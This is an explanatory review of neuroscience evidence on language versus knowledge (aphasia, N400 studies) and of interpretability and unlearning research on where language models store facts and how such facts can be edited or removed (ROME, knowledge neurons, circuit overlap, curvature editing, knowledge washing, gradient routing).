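### Losing grammar and keeping facts

Brain damage can also produce the opposite pattern. People with global aphasia, usually after a large stroke, can barely speak or understand speech. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and think about what another person is thinking, according to CARTA's *Language and thought are not the same thing*, a summary of work by Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley. The distinction between formal and functional competence in language models draws on such evidence.

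Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, tested two men with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R. The men saw drawings of likely events, such as a policeman arresting a criminal, and unlikely ones, such as a criminal arresting a policeman. To tell which was which, they had to work out who was doing what and compare it with what they knew about the world. S.A. was right 91.0% of the time and P.R. 84.6%, while healthy people of their age averaged 95.7%.

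The researchers then showed the same drawings, each with a written sentence, and asked whether the sentence matched the drawing. The mismatched sentences swapped the two roles. Healthy people scored 98.3%, S.A. 60.8% and P.R. 46.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet both men matched more than 90% of single spoken words to pictures. They probably knew what "cop", "criminal" and "arresting" meant, but couldn't reliably use word order to tell who was arresting whom.

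Ivanova and colleagues also scanned healthy adults and found that their language areas became active when they judged the drawings. But the two men, who had lost most of those areas on the left side, could still do the task fairly well. So activity in a brain region is weak evidence that a task needs that region, and the same is true of activity in part of a language model.

Reasoning can also survive severe aphasia. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, tested two people with the condition, G.S. and S.A., who appears to be the man from the earlier experiment. Both performed at or near chance on grammar tests. They had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as reversing the list. S.A. solved 19 of 25 problems and G.S. 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people.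 Both were also much better than average for their age at completing patterns of shapes.

These are very few people, and other evidence suggests that reasoning does depend on language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas with different functions, so two abilities may decline together without depending on each other. Their argument is persuasive for adults, since a few clear cases are enough to show that someone can reason without much grammar. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether people need language to learn to reason in the first place. The men with aphasia had also learned about the world through decades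 of living in it, whereas a model trained only on text learns its facts and its grammar from the same sentences.

People with semantic dementia lose concepts but keep grammar, and the reverse happens in aphasia, which is close to a double dissociation. Even so, grammar doesn't seem to have its own area in the brain, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that no language area handles only grammar. If the brain has a division here, it may be between language, including grammar and much of word meaning, and other kinds of thinking.

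### White trains and sour trains

Patients show which abilities people can lose, but not how a healthy reader combines grammar, word meaning and facts from moment to moment. In 2004, researchers in Nijmegen in the Netherlands studied this by recording the brain's electrical activity as 30 people read sentences one word at a time. One sentence described Dutch trains as yellow and very crowded, and other versions replaced "yellow" with "white" or "sour". Dutch people know that their trains are yellow, so they can tell that the "white" version is false, though a train could be white. "Sour" makes the sentence nonsense, because the word applies to things like food.

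The researchers measured the N400, a negative change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is harder to fit into its context. The responses to "sour" and "white" began and peaked at about the same time, although the one to "sour" was slightly larger. The response to "white" should have come later if, as a two-stage account of reading holds, people first work out what a sentence means and only then check it against what they know. On that account, "sour" should cause trouble in the first stage and "white" only in the second. Brain scans also showed that both words increased activity in the same part of the left frontal lobe.

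The original sentences used different words, which could have affected the results. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) avoided this by using the same critical word in each kind of sentence, and their results agreed with the earlier ones. A two-stage account could still be correct only if the second stage follows the first too quickly for the recordings to separate them.

Healthy readers seem to use facts as soon as they use word meanings, but this timing doesn't show where the brain stores either kind of knowledge. A reader could draw on two separate stores at the same moment, or on one store that holds both. The N400 may also partly reflect surprise, since a Dutch reader expects "yellow" and sees a different word in both cases. Despite the similar timing, the brain also responded differently to the two words. "White" was followed by a burst of fast electrical rhythms that "sour" didn't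 produce, while "sour" strengthened a slower rhythm.

A foreigner who had never seen a Dutch train would presumably have no difficulty reading that Dutch trains are white. They would understand the sentence without knowing it was false.

### What the text leaves out

The evidence from people suggests that a reader who lacks many facts about a subject can still follow the grammar of a text about it, but is worse at working out things the writer didn't say. However, none of these studies tested people who had lost their knowledge of just one subject. The pupils never had the knowledge, and people with semantic dementia lose concepts of every kind.

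If a model could lose only its facts about warfarin, it might read about the drug the way a pupil who knows little about baseball reads about a game. It should understand a passage that explains the drug, but have more trouble with one that assumes the reader already knows the facts.

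## Do language models handle grammar and facts with different parts?

Training might give a language model separate parts for grammar and facts, even though nobody designs it that way. This separation would probably make it easier to remove a model's facts about warfarin without harming its ability to understand text. Researchers look for separate parts by changing a model's activations while it runs and checking which answers change. They have found that models use largely different components to choose the right form of a word and to solve reasoning problems, but the evidence about facts is much weaker.

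### How a model recalls a fact

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a feed-forward layer processes each token's list on its own. Both add their results to the list, so for any token:

new list = old list + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

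The model predicts the next token from the final list at the last position. When it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", information about the Space Needle has to reach that position, and only attention can move it there.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for the activations that matter most in this process. The study ran each prompt three times through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. In the first run, the model answered normally and the researchers saved its activations. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation. If the model then answers "Seattle" again, that activation must carry much of the information needed for the answer.

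Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers mattered much more than attention at that token, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the Space Needle as they process its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last position.

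A year later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues described the process in more detail in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied the same model and a larger one, GPT-J, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

A language model begins recalling facts about a subject at the subject's name. Geva and colleagues translated the activations there into the words they most resembled, and for "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 closest words came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, even after the researchers left out common words. That share fell by about 88% when they cancelled the contributions of ten early feed-forward layers in a row, but by less than 30% when they cancelled those of attention.

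Meanwhile, attention brings the relation ("is owned by") to the last position, followed in later layers by information about the subject. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject's name in those layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

At this point, attention has to select as well as copy, picking out the owner from everything else the model has retrieved about Beats Music. Just before this step, the subject's activations ranked the right answer only about 1,000th among possible words, on average. In 68.2% of the prompts, attention in at least one layer then ranked it first.

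The two accounts differ on where the facts are stored. Meng and colleagues emphasise feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, while Geva and colleagues emphasise earlier ones. Geva and colleagues also found that some attention heads store links between subjects and answers in their own weights. In GPT-2 XL, they found such a head for 30.2% of the answers that attention picked out, and the links were spread over 150 heads. Removing facts only from the feed-forward layers could therefore leave some in the attention heads.

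Other heads, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls "relation heads", use the relation in the prompt and hardly use the subject's name, though early results suggest that they depend more on the subject in larger models. In a question about France's capital, such a head would raise the probability of many capitals at once. This explains why wrong answers of the right type often come close behind the correct one. Predicting a city after "the capital of France is" seems closer to knowing what "capital" means than to knowing anything about France. If so, recalling even a single fact involves both word meaning and knowledge of the world.

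### Knowledge neurons

A feed-forward layer first computes a few thousand numbers, called neurons. Each active neuron then adds its own fixed pattern to the token's list. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) proposed that each fact depends on a handful of these neurons. The researchers looked for them in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They raised each neuron gradually from zero to its usual value and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded along the way. They called the neurons with the highest totals the "knowledge neurons" for that fact.

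Each fact was linked to about four neurons, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same type, such as two countries' capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. These results suggested that switching off a few neurons could remove a fact.

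Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to look for neurons linked to a rule of grammar. They gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and found only two neurons. One appeared in 93% of cases with "this" and 75% with "that". The other appeared in every case with "these" or "those".

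Switching off the plural neuron made BERT less likely to produce other plural words, including "both" and "several". But it had the same effect on "scattered", which can also describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". People use "scattered" mostly with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together more than a grammatical rule.

The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may handle both. The evidence doesn't establish this, because two neurons in the same layer can have different functions, and a method that works on both grammar and facts may simply be a good way to find influential neurons. But their result is evidence against trying to remove facts by cutting out whole layers.

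A bigger problem for knowledge neurons is that changing them often doesn't change the model's answer. Switching off the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's correct choices. In tests of factual knowledge on two other models, cited by Niu and colleagues, editing the knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.70 to 0.50, a drop of about 29%, the model still answers "Paris".

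In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) disputes that such neurons store facts, at least in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights. Balogh repeated the search on 20 factual prompts and found largely the same neurons each time. Eight of them each appeared for 16 to 19 of the prompts. A neuron that stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France should not also appear for a prompt about Jupiter.

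Switching off the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh attributes this to the neurons making very common words such as "the" and "and" more likely, so that they compete with the right answer, which attention has already supplied.

Balogh also measured how much this feed-forward layer could contribute to an answer by itself. The layer ranked the right word in its top ten for only 18 of 160 prompts. It did best where the wording left little choice, as in "300,000 km per second", but for the capital of France it ranked "Paris" 6,092nd.

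This result comes from one layer of one small model, and Balogh accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle of a network may help to retrieve facts. The result is therefore compatible with the account by Geva and colleagues, in which most of the recall happens before the last layer. But it shows that a neuron can strongly affect a factual answer without storing the fact.

### Do grammar tasks share a circuit?

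Most abilities need many components working together, so comparing single neurons may miss how a model is organised. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough on its own for the model to do a task.

To test whether a small set of a model's connections, called a circuit, can handle verb agreement, researchers used "The keys on the cabinet", which needs "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". They ran the model on the first phrase, but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it has for the second. If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit is enough to handle the agreement. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, these circuits contained between about 0.7% and 3% of a model's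 connections.

They did this in five models with two to eight billion weights. Five of the ten tasks tested formal competence, such as making "trults" the plural of the invented word "trult". The other five tested functional competence, and four of those concerned reasoning or keeping track of a situation, such as working out who received a bottle of water. Only one, naming a country's capital, tested memory for facts, and they also ran that task in reverse. Completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower" counted as formal because it tests word meaning, though it could equally count as testing a fact about roses.

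Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task performance is how well the circuit for one task can do another:

(circuit's score − score with everything corrupted) / (whole model's score − score with everything corrupted)

A circuit that does the other task as well as the whole model scores 1, and one that is no help scores 0.

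| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The formal circuits overlap only slightly more with one another than with the functional ones. If models had a single network for grammar, the formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and very little with the functional ones. For comparison, the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43.

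The formal and functional circuits may overlap because the functional tasks were written in English, so the model needed its grammar to read them. To check this, the researchers added simple arithmetic and a task of repeating random tokens. Circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones. Most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between feed-forward layers, and every feed-forward layer in a model belonged to every circuit. Removing a whole feed-forward layer to erase some facts would therefore also remove something the model uses for grammar.

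Testing circuits on each other's tasks shows more of a division. Circuits did better on tasks of their own kind, and when the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. Naming capitals and the reverse task formed a small group separate from both the formal tasks and the other functional tasks. We would expect this if models recall facts with separate machinery, but these two tasks cover only one kind of fact.

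Overlap and cross-task performance differ because overlap counts every shared connection equally, regardless of how much it affects the output. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share ten. Their overlap is 10 out of 190, or about 0.05. Each circuit may still do the other's task fairly well if those ten connections account for most of the performance on both tasks, but it will probably fail if they contribute very little. Cross-task performance depends on what the shared connections do, so it is the more useful guide to whether two tasks rely on the same parts of the model. It can also be misleading, since a circuit may score well partly because it leaves out connections that hurt performance on the task.

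Even by this measure, grammar tasks don't all share a single circuit. A median of 0.11 means that the circuit for one grammar task typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

### Removing the neurons for language

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to one ability when a model loses the parts that another ability uses. The study used six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights, and 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. A physical question might be whether a heavy iron chain sinks in a swimming pool, and a social one might be how Ali feels after winning a competition.

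Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". The researchers scored every feed-forward neuron by multiplying how much its activity changed between the versions by how sensitive the model's answer was to that activity. A neuron needs both to score highly. Many neurons may respond to the difference between "key" and "keys" without affecting the choice of verb.

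They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

The more important test was ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a model to see which abilities get worse. Han and colleagues replaced the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Ablating neurons for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points, but on tasks in the other domains by only 0.46 points. Ablating neurons from the other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.38 points. Losses in both directions make this a double dissociation.

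The 20.4-point figure overstates how much language depends on these neurons, because the researchers gave each neuron the value it would have had for the version with the opposite answer. This adds wrong information as well as removing correct information. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, performance on other language tasks fell by 19.6 points with this method but by only 8.5 when the neurons were set to zero. The effect on other domains was below one point with both methods, so the damage was largely limited to language.

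Ablation was less selective when the researchers removed the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%. Accuracy in the same model fell by 43.0 points on tasks within a domain and by 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. Removing everything a model knows about medicine might well require ablating more than 0.1% of its neurons, and accuracy on other subjects could then fall further too.

However, factual recall is not one of the four domains. The physical problems require some everyday knowledge, such as that iron sinks, but no task requires recalling a capital city or the name of an enzyme. The study shows that models can keep language and reasoning fairly separate, which makes a similar division between language and facts more plausible, but it didn't test that division.

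Adding a set of factual questions might not have settled the matter either. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position before the answer. According to Meng and Geva and their colleagues, feed-forward layers do much of their processing of a fact earlier, at the subject's name, so this method could miss many of the neurons that matter most for recall.

The models could still answer the social and physical problems after the ablation of these "language neurons". The problems were in ordinary English, so the models must have understood them. Their output contained errors of grammar and word form, but the reasoning was mostly sound. The neurons seem to help a model choose the form of the next word, and reading must rely largely on something else.

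### Separating a culture from its language

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) comes closer to separating knowledge from language. Namazifard and Galke looked for neurons that respond to Danish culture, for example, but not to the Danish language in general. They studied four models and six cultures, each paired with a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian.

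They recorded how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in each language, and picked the 1% whose activity was most concentrated in particular languages. They repeated this with text about each culture, including proverbs, social norms and answers to surveys about values. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not among the neurons for the matching language. They call these pure culture neurons.

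Setting all of a culture's neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on their predictions for text from other cultures. The pure culture neurons alone accounted for about 76% of the damage. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had almost no effect.

This suggests that a model can store much of its knowledge of a culture outside the neurons most specific to that culture's language. But the 1% cut-off is arbitrary, and a neuron that responds strongly to Danish could narrowly miss it. That neuron might then count as purely cultural only because the cultural texts include so much Danish. The texts also cover dialect, politeness and slang, which are closer to language than to facts. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, so it isn't clear whether a model without its Danish culture neurons would lose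 facts about Danish customs, write less natural Danish, or have trouble understanding an article about Denmark.

### Finding a fact and removing it

Suppose researchers did find the place where a model recalls a fact. They might expect to be able to change the fact there, and Meng and colleagues developed a method for doing so, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats part of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. A matrix of weights, W, multiplies a key k, the pattern of activity for "Space Needle", to give a value that leads to "Seattle". To make the model answer "Paris" instead, ROME chooses a value v that leads to "Paris" and replaces W with:

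W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the Space Needle's key now leads to "Paris". The matrix C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it limits the edit's effect on other keys. In one test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

The old fact can survive such an edit. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model wrote that the capital of Canada is Rome, but it still linked Ottawa to Canada when a sentence began with "Ottawa", and it still named Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" and a dentist for "tooth pain". The edits changed the model's answer to one wording but left much of the underlying information in place.

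*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that changing a fact at a particular site doesn't show that the site was necessary or the best one to edit. Geva and colleagues note that the same work showed researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the places where these methods locate it. This is possible because each layer adds to what the earlier layers produced. If an early layer contributes a pattern for "Seattle", an edit in a later layer can add a stronger one for "Paris" without changing the weights behind "Seattle". That may be good enough for someone who only wants a different answer, but it is a poor result for someone who wants the fact gone.

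Removing a fact cleanly also requires that the weights involved do little else. Tracing where a model recalls that fluconazole blocks CYP2C9 would show that certain activations matter for that answer, but not whether the weights that produce them also help the model recognise fluconazole as a drug or follow a passage that mentions it. Meng et al. and Geva et al. traced recall with closed-book prompts, so their experiments can't show how many of the same components a model uses when the prompt states the fact.

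## What is lost when the weights that store facts are cut out?

If a model uses different weights to recall a fact and to read it in a passage, deleting the ones used for recall should lower its closed-book scores and leave its open-book scores alone. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this result in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They deleted parts of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The edited model kept 74 to 86% of its original score on closed-book questions and 93 to 99% on open-book ones. They wanted to stop the model from reciting its training text word for word, not to remove facts, and they chose what to delete by a property called curvature.

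### Curvature

Researchers call the penalty that training reduces the loss. In a trained model, small changes to the weights mostly raise the loss, but some raise it far more than others. Suppose someone moves the weights a small distance t in one direction, which means changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. The loss then rises by about

½ × h × t²

where h is the curvature in that direction. If t is 0.1, a curvature of 20 adds 0.1 to the loss and a curvature of 0.02 adds only 0.0001. A direction with low curvature is flat.

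Nobody can measure the curvature of a large model in full. A single matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, and the table F that describes its curvature has an entry for every pair of them, or a trillion in all. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which builds F from two much smaller tables:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. For each token, a lists the activations that enter the matrix, and g lists how sensitive the loss is to each number that comes out. A is the average of aaᵀ over about 20 million tokens of text, and G is the average of ggᵀ. For the matrix with a million weights, A and G have only a million entries each.

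A weight affects the loss only if it receives some input and the loss depends on its output, so K-FAC estimates curvature by multiplying a measure of each. Suppose a change to the weight matrix adds an output pattern u when the input contains a pattern v. The curvature along that change is the average of (u·g)² × (v·a)², where a is the input to the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. K-FAC replaces this with the average of (u·g)² times the average of (v·a)², which is exact only if the two quantities are uncorrelated.

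### Choosing what to delete

The next step is to find the patterns that matter most, using the eigenvectors of the two tables, A and G. Each eigenvector v_j of A is a pattern of input, and its eigenvalue μ_j measures how strongly that pattern occurs on average. Each eigenvector u_i of G is a pattern of output, and its eigenvalue λ_i measures how much the loss depends on that pattern. The curvature for a pair of patterns is λ_i × μ_j.

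Merullo and colleagues then rewrote the weight matrix W in terms of these patterns:

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

The columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors. The entry C_ij measures how strongly W turns input pattern j into output pattern i. So far the model is unchanged, because U_G C U_Aᵀ equals W.

The edit sets some entries of C to zero. It keeps the pairs with the largest λ_i × μ_j, working down the list until their sum reaches a chosen fraction ρ of the total. Suppose that λ = (4, 1), μ = (3, 1) and ρ = 0.8. The products are:

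| | μ₁ = 3 | μ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 4 | 12 | 4 |
| λ₂ = 1 | 3 | 1 |

They add up to 20, so the edit has to keep at least 16. The two largest, 12 and 4, add up to exactly 16, so C₁₁ and C₁₂ stay, and C₂₁ and C₂₂ become zero. The size of the entries in C doesn't affect which ones stay. If C₂₂ were 7 and C₁₂ only 2, the edit would still delete C₂₂, because text on average hardly depends on it.

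Multiplying by the eigenvectors again turns the edited C back into ordinary weights. In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers set ρ to 0.6 and edited two of the three matrices in each of feed-forward layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. They chose these layers by testing which combination best suppressed recitation.

### Why memorised text depends on flat directions

Memorised text can depend on directions that are flat on average, even though each passage is sensitive to changes in its own directions. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved, since a slight change to the weights can ruin the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts hides this curvature. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text out of 1,000 and zero for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction, with a curvature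 of 2 for every text, has an average of 2. The edit would delete the first direction long before the second, although the first matters far more to the one text that uses it.

Measurements of the model's activity fit this account. In layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the input patterns 23.1% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages did.

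Facts should show the same effect to a lesser degree. The weights for grammar should have high average curvature because almost every sentence depends on grammar, but the name of a small company's chief executive helps to predict very few sentences.

### What the model lost

| Kind of task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
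| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit stopped the model from reciting most of the passages it had memorised, as the researchers intended. They gave it the first 64 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. Its success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, it fell to 16.1%.

Facts that come up often in training text survived much better than rare ones. The model's scores for countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by only a few points, but its score for companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The frequency ranking is rough and comes from the training data of an earlier OLMo model. The edit seems to separate knowledge by how often the model uses it, which only partly matches the division between facts and language, so a rare word or an unusual construction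 might be damaged as much as a rare fact.

The effect on arithmetic also makes it hard to say that the edit removed facts and spared reasoning. In one problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of such word problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. However, its score on working out whether expressions such as "False or not True" are true rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need weights with few other uses. If the model had memorised sums, its arithmetic would be more like recall than logic.

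### How much of the open-book score comes from reading?

TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, gives the most useful comparison because the researchers tested models on it both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. They also tested a model edited with BalancedSubnet, an older method that searches for the weights behind a chosen set of memorised passages and switches them off.

| Model | Without the page | With the page |
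|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| After the curvature edit | 64.8% | 72.0% |
| After BalancedSubnet | 76.6% | 70.8% |

The original model did slightly worse with the page than without it, so it could probably answer most of these questions from memory. The edited model still answered 64.8% of them correctly without the page, and many of its correct answers with the page may also have come from memory. But it did 7.2 points better with the page, so reading must account for at least that much of its score. Testing it on altered or invented passages would show how much of the rest also came from reading.

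The curvature edit lowers the closed-book score more, while BalancedSubnet lowers the open-book score slightly more. If both differences are real, the scores can't depend on a single quantity, by the same argument as for a double dissociation. However, the open-book scores differ by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. BalancedSubnet also makes the model write nonsense when given text it has memorised, which might include some of the Wikipedia pages.

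Even on a generous reading of these results, the edited model kept most of its facts, possibly because the edit came too late in the network. Meng et al. and Geva et al. found that other models retrieve much of their stored information about a subject in early or middle layers, whereas the edited layers are about three-quarters of the way through this one.

Removing the weights also did some general damage. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text, roughly the difference between choosing among 19 equally likely tokens and choosing among 23. Some of this may be due to the missing facts, since a model that has lost a name can't predict it. Merullo and colleagues don't claim the memories are gone for good, and they expect that further training would bring some back.

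The edit also can't be aimed at a subject such as warfarin, because it removes whatever the model rarely uses on general text. More recent methods use K-FAC to make targeted changes. *CrispEdit* (2026) restricts edits to directions in which the loss is flat for the abilities the model should keep, and *CurvDelta* (2026) takes a similar approach to teaching a model new material and unlearning old material. If no permitted direction has a curvature above κ, the loss on the material to be kept should rise by at most ½κ times the squared size of the change. But this limits only the average loss, and the results from OLMo-2 suggest that such a change would be most likely to damage rare facts about other subjects.

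### Removing a long list of facts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, started from a list of facts to remove, and from the hypothesis that a model's knowledge can be disentangled from its reasoning. Like ROME, their method treats a feed-forward matrix as a lookup table, but it only spoils the old value for a key instead of writing a new one. Wang and colleagues looked for the change to the matrix, Δ, that does the following:

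maximise ‖ΔK_w‖², while keeping ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

K_w contains the keys for the facts to remove, and K stands for keys in general, which the researchers estimated from a large body of text. The change should therefore disturb the output for the listed facts as much as possible, and disturb all other output no more than β allows. The researchers applied the change to several layers in turn, and dropped a fact from the list once the model could no longer produce it.

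In practice the method needs a good starting point. Wang and colleagues got theirs by using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit thousands of facts at once, to make the model stop writing where the answer should come. When they started from random numbers instead, GPT-2 XL kept 88% of the facts on one list.

Researchers tested two models on three lists of facts. To check other abilities, they also had the models predict the last word of short narrative passages, which requires following the whole passage.

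| Facts on the list | Model | Known before | Still known after | Last-word test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,086 | GPT-2 XL | 1,212 | 0.5% | 51.2%, 51.1% |
| 19,086 | GPT-J | 1,951 | 4.5% | 68.3%, 67.0% |
| 20,877 | GPT-2 XL | 3,680 | 10.9% | 51.2%, 47.4% |
| 20,877 | GPT-J | 5,702 | 8.6% | 68.3%, 67.2% |
| 332,036 | GPT-2 XL | 26,896 | 19.3% | 51.2%, 46.6% |
| 332,036 | GPT-J | 40,182 | 13.9% | 68.3%, 65.7% |

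Both models lost much of their knowledge with only modest damage to their other abilities, and this was particularly true of GPT-J, the larger model. By contrast, reversing training on the longest list destroyed both models, raising their perplexities above ten billion. But the damage grows as the removal becomes more thorough. On the list of 20,877 facts, setting β to 0.1 left GPT-2 XL with 43.2% of what it had known and a last-word score of 50.6%. With β at 0.5, it kept only 2.4% of the facts, but its last-word score fell to 31.7%.

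Wang and colleagues describe the last-word test as a test of reasoning, along with tests of choosing plausible sentence endings and answering grade-school science questions. All three are fairly weak evidence about reasoning, and the science questions partly test facts. The last-word test is more interesting as a test of reading, since it shows that the models could still follow a narrative about as well as before. But none of the tests included a passage containing a fact the model had lost.

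Some of the facts may remain. A fact counted as lost if the right answer didn't appear in the model's next ten tokens. Given "Magnus Carlsen, who holds a citizenship from", the edited model continued with "Denmark" instead of "Norway". That error doesn't show whether the model would also fail to name a Norwegian chess champion.

Wang and colleagues found that changing these feed-forward layers could also harm the models' performance on the other tests, and concluded that the same layers matter for both knowledge and reasoning. This fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that every circuit they examined included every feed-forward layer. Separating knowledge from reasoning would then require choosing the right change to a matrix that both use. The abstract of *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* published by ICLR in 2025 no longer mentions the hypothesis that the two can be separated.

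### Giving a subject its own weights

All these edits require finding facts that ordinary training has already spread through a model. Another approach is to choose where the model will store facts about a subject before it learns any of them.

During training, an algorithm computes a gradient for every weight, showing how to change it to lower the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking some of these changes depending on the text. When the model trains on text about a chosen subject, only the weights in a set-aside part of the network change, and the developer deletes that part after training.

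Researchers trained a small model on children's stories and set extra neurons aside for stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Deleting those neurons made the model worse at predicting such stories. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting the neurons worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, though it also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other stories.

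The method can work with incomplete labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the set-aside neurons have learned something about forests, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. In another model, the researchers steered learning about only the word "California" into one number in the activations. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never singled out.

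Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking and used it to remove biology. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they set aside one attention head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096. Training then followed three rules:

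- On biology articles, the model used all its weights but changed only those set aside for biology.
- On a tenth of the other articles, it had to manage with the set-aside weights switched off.
- On the remaining articles, it trained as usual.

After training, the researchers set the biology weights to zero. They measured the damage by how much less training an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. The reduction was 99% for biology articles, 38% for the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 5% for culture, geography and history. For a model trained without the biology articles, it was 95% for biology and 7% for the related subjects.

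The model may never have learned much biology. Before the deletion, it was already as bad at biology as an ordinary model with 85% less training, because the set-aside weights were too few, or too isolated, to learn the subject well. In a version with more of these weights and looser rules, the model was as good at biology before the deletion as an ordinary model with 30% less training, and after the deletion it was only as good as one with 88% less. This drop is better evidence that the deleted weights contained the knowledge.

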